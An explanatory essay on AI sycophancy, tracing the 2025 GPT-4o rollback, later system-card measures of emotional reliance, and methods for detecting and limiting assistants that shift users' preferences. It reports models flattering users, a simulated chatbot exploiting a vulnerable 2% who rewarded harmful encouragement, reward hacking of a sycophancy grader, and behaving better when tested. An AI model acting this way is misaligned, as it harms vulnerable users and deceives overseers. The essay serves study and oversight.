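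OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may have measured users' reactions correctly, since people often like flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users approved. Three days is too short for users' preferences to shift much, so the episode is evidence that training on ratings can exploit tastes people already have. A gradual change in tastes would be harder to notice, because users who had come to like flattery would have no reason to complain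 about it.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and announce small updates and their known limitations. Another proposal was to let volunteers try some versions early. This may help less, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot could be quite unlike the people it would harm.

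### What system cards now measure

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. Early A/B tests with real users offer some reassurance, as sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

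In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a measure of emotional reliance. It tests whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. That month's update raised compliance from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI later added tests in which simulated users respond to what the model writes, over long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August 2026 update, reports the results for several versions. Converted to the share of replies that broke the emotional-reliance rules, they are:

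| Version | Simulated conversations | Tests for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5% | 7.3% |

OpenAI made both tests deliberately difficult, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. The tests for under-18s also apply stricter rules, so the columns can't be compared. OpenAI describes Sol as largely comparable to the June update on emotional reliance, although Sol's violation rate was more than three times as high.

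Self-harm violations in the simulated conversations rose significantly, in the statistical sense, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released Sol anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a warning. But the live test in August counted undesirable responses, which is much better evidence of safety than whether users liked the model's responses.

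A live test needs a lot of data to detect rare failures. If 0.02% of replies break a rule, developers would have to grade about 118,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to do some of this testing before release. The company has the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations, grades the results and compares them with the old model's results from the same exercise. The method predicted that the share of replies breaking the mental-health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because only the last reply is new, the method can't show how people would behave after months with the new model.

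The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. OpenAI was still using simulated conversations about mental health when it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* in October 2026.

Outside researchers have found a similar long-run improvement. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer interface, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

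These tests all measure what the assistant writes, so an assistant could do well on every one of them without anyone having measured its response slope.

### Why averages hide a small group

In the simulated therapy experiment, a chatbot learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. If a new version started encouraging harmful urges in all of those users and treated everyone else as before, the share of all users affected would rise by 2 percentage points. That is the largest increase that behaviour aimed at 2% of users can cause.

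The average rating may even improve. If 2% of users are targeted and their approval rises from 50% to 100%, approval among all users rises by 1 percentage point, and the new version would score better in an A/B test. For an assistant with a billion weekly users, 2% is 20 million people.

A small random sample may also contain none of them:

chance that a sample of n users includes nobody from the 2% = 0.98ⁿ

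If 2% of users belong to the group, developers need 149 users for a 95% chance of including even one member, and they would learn very little from one person. For a 95% chance of including at least 30, they would need about 2,000 users, and they would still have to work out which ones belonged to the group.

Deliberately including vulnerable users is much more efficient. If developers simulate 100 of them and the harmful behaviour never appears, its true rate among such users is probably below 3%. But developers have to correct the overall average afterwards. If the behaviour affects 60% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others, a test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 30.5%, while the rate in a population with 2% vulnerable users would be about 2.2%. Developers should also report the 60%, because readers can't work it out from either average.

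### A test before release

A test for the running example could have four steps:

1. **Create simulated users in matched pairs.** Both have quarrelled with the same friend, for example, but one readily questions the assistant's advice and the other depends on it. The clues to this should vary. Some should be in the assistant's stored memories, and others should emerge only as the user talks.
2. **Simulate many sessions.** Each user returns perhaps 20 times, with the assistant's memory switched on. Graders record the validating share and any harmful advice in each session, since an assistant may behave well at first and change as it learns about the user.
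3. **Give the same users to older versions.** Transluce points out that real users never have the same conversation twice, so only simulation allows this kind of controlled comparison. Developers should include the previous version and one fixed older version. If they tolerate any increase below 3 points, ten releases that each add 2 points will all pass, although together they add 20.
4. **Report every subgroup separately.** Each result needs the number of users and a range of uncertainty. The developers should decide beforehand how bad the worst result can be before they cancel the release.

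The Youth AI Safety Institute, an American organisation, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections held up, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch.

The simulated users should include people with ordinary problems. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most mental health evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. It describes a benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. A year of one-sided advice could do harm even when the questions are as ordinary as whether to apologise to a friend.

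Simulation can show how an assistant treats people who are easily influenced but, like the earlier simulations of recommender systems, it can't show how easily real people are influenced. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of the alignment tests in its Astra card.

### Monitoring after release

To measure the response slope in a deployed product, developers can randomly assign a small share of users to a comparison version. The current model with its tone fixed is a better comparison than an old model, because it gets other improvements but its validating share does not change with users' ratings. An old model would soon be worse at everything, which would confuse the results.

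Suppose the comparison group gets 30% validation and everyone else gets 45%. If the slope is 0.5 and individual preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% range for the slope is about 0.4 to 0.6 with 1,400 people in each group.

Developers should repeat the measurement, because slow adaptation can look like weak adaptation. If users move a fifth of the way towards their eventual preference in each period, as in the earlier example, a slope of 0.5 will look like 0.34 after five periods and 0.45 after ten. If the slope is still rising, the current setting has not yet had its full effect.

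Developers should ask a sample of users to rate the same advice twice, immediately and several weeks later. If a new version gets better immediate ratings but worse delayed ones, it has probably become more pleasing without becoming more useful. If both improve, they need a comparison group to help show whether the advice is better or the users have changed.

Before they see any results, the developers need to set a threshold for stopping. Suppose they let the assistant raise the share of validation users want by at most 15 points. The expected increase is the slope multiplied by the exposure, so a 45% setting with a slope of 0.5 gives 22.5 points. Because this exceeds the limit, they would have to stop retraining on current users' ratings and reduce the setting to 30%. A more cautious rule would use the top of the range for the slope, 0.6, and limit the setting to 25%. A larger study would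 narrow this range and might justify a higher setting, so the cautious rule gives developers a reason to measure the slope more accurately.

Frequent checks create false alarms. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Developers can demand stronger evidence at each check, or confirm a result before acting on it. For serious harms such as encouraging self-harm, they should pause first and confirm afterwards. The assistant can stay online during a pause, because developers can keep the last acceptable version and continue fixing its other faults. A company that retrains every few hours would need to automate the pause.

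### Telling the causes apart

A rise in approval after a release can come from preference shift, from users who rate strategically to steer the system, or from the departure of dissatisfied users. The table shows what developers would see if only one of these were happening:

| Signal | Preferences are shifting | Users are gaming the system | Dissatisfied users are leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings over time | Drift towards what the assistant provides | Change when the person learns how ratings are used | Stay about the same |
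| Private choice between two styles, with no effect on training | Differs from the comparison group's choice | Matches the comparison group's choice | Matches once people who left are included |
| Immediate and delayed ratings | Both rise for the same people | Immediate ratings differ from private, delayed ones | Both averages rise, but individuals' ratings don't |
| Number of users | Steady or rising | Steady | Falls, mostly among people who gave low ratings |
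| Measured response slope | Grows with exposure, then levels off | Near zero when people choose privately | Near zero once people who left are included |

Departures can mislead developers even when they have a randomly assigned comparison group. In the earlier example, the average preference rose from 30% to 37% only because 25 users left. If nobody left the comparison group, the developers would see a 7-point difference even though the assistant hadn't changed anyone's preferences. Developers need to survey people who have left and keep counting everyone in their originally assigned group.

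The causes can also occur together. Someone may rate strategically for months, then come to like the style they were trying to avoid. Their private choice is then more useful than their ratings, because it shows what they want now without the influence of strategy.

### Costs and commercial pressure

People in a comparison group may miss out on a real improvement, but developers often don't know whether a change is an improvement until they have made the comparison. Anyone who had kept the old GPT-4o in April 2025 would have been better off. If developers hold only the tone constant, the group misses less, because it still gets more accurate answers and safety fixes. This doesn't help if the tone itself is the problem. If developers find that the comparison version discourages people from seeking urgent help, they should change it for everyone, even though they will lose data.

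Following individuals for months also threatens their privacy, especially if developers label some of them as vulnerable. Asking for consent and keeping only ratings and survey answers, rather than whole conversations, would reduce the risk. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic, then published a dataset designed to protect the privacy of the people it describes. But asking for consent makes the sample less representative. If the vulnerable 2% make up only 0.5% of those who agree, developers need 598 participants instead of 149 for a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable person. They would have to recruit vulnerable people deliberately and rely more on simulation.

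Commercial pressure is harder to deal with, because the harmful version may have better ratings and keep more users. Flattery sometimes drives people away eventually, but if users' preferences shift, they may stay and be satisfied, and the company then has no commercial reason to correct the problem. Stopping thresholds therefore work best when the company publishes them in advance and lets someone who isn't responsible for growth enforce them.

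Outside testers provide a further check, but so far they depend on developers for information about real users. Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to get the access it needed. Outsiders can test an assistant's replies without such help, but they can't assign a developer's users to a comparison group. Unless regulators require developers to measure and publish the response slope, developers can choose not to. They can also relax a threshold once meeting it becomes expensive, though others will be able to see the change if the original was published.
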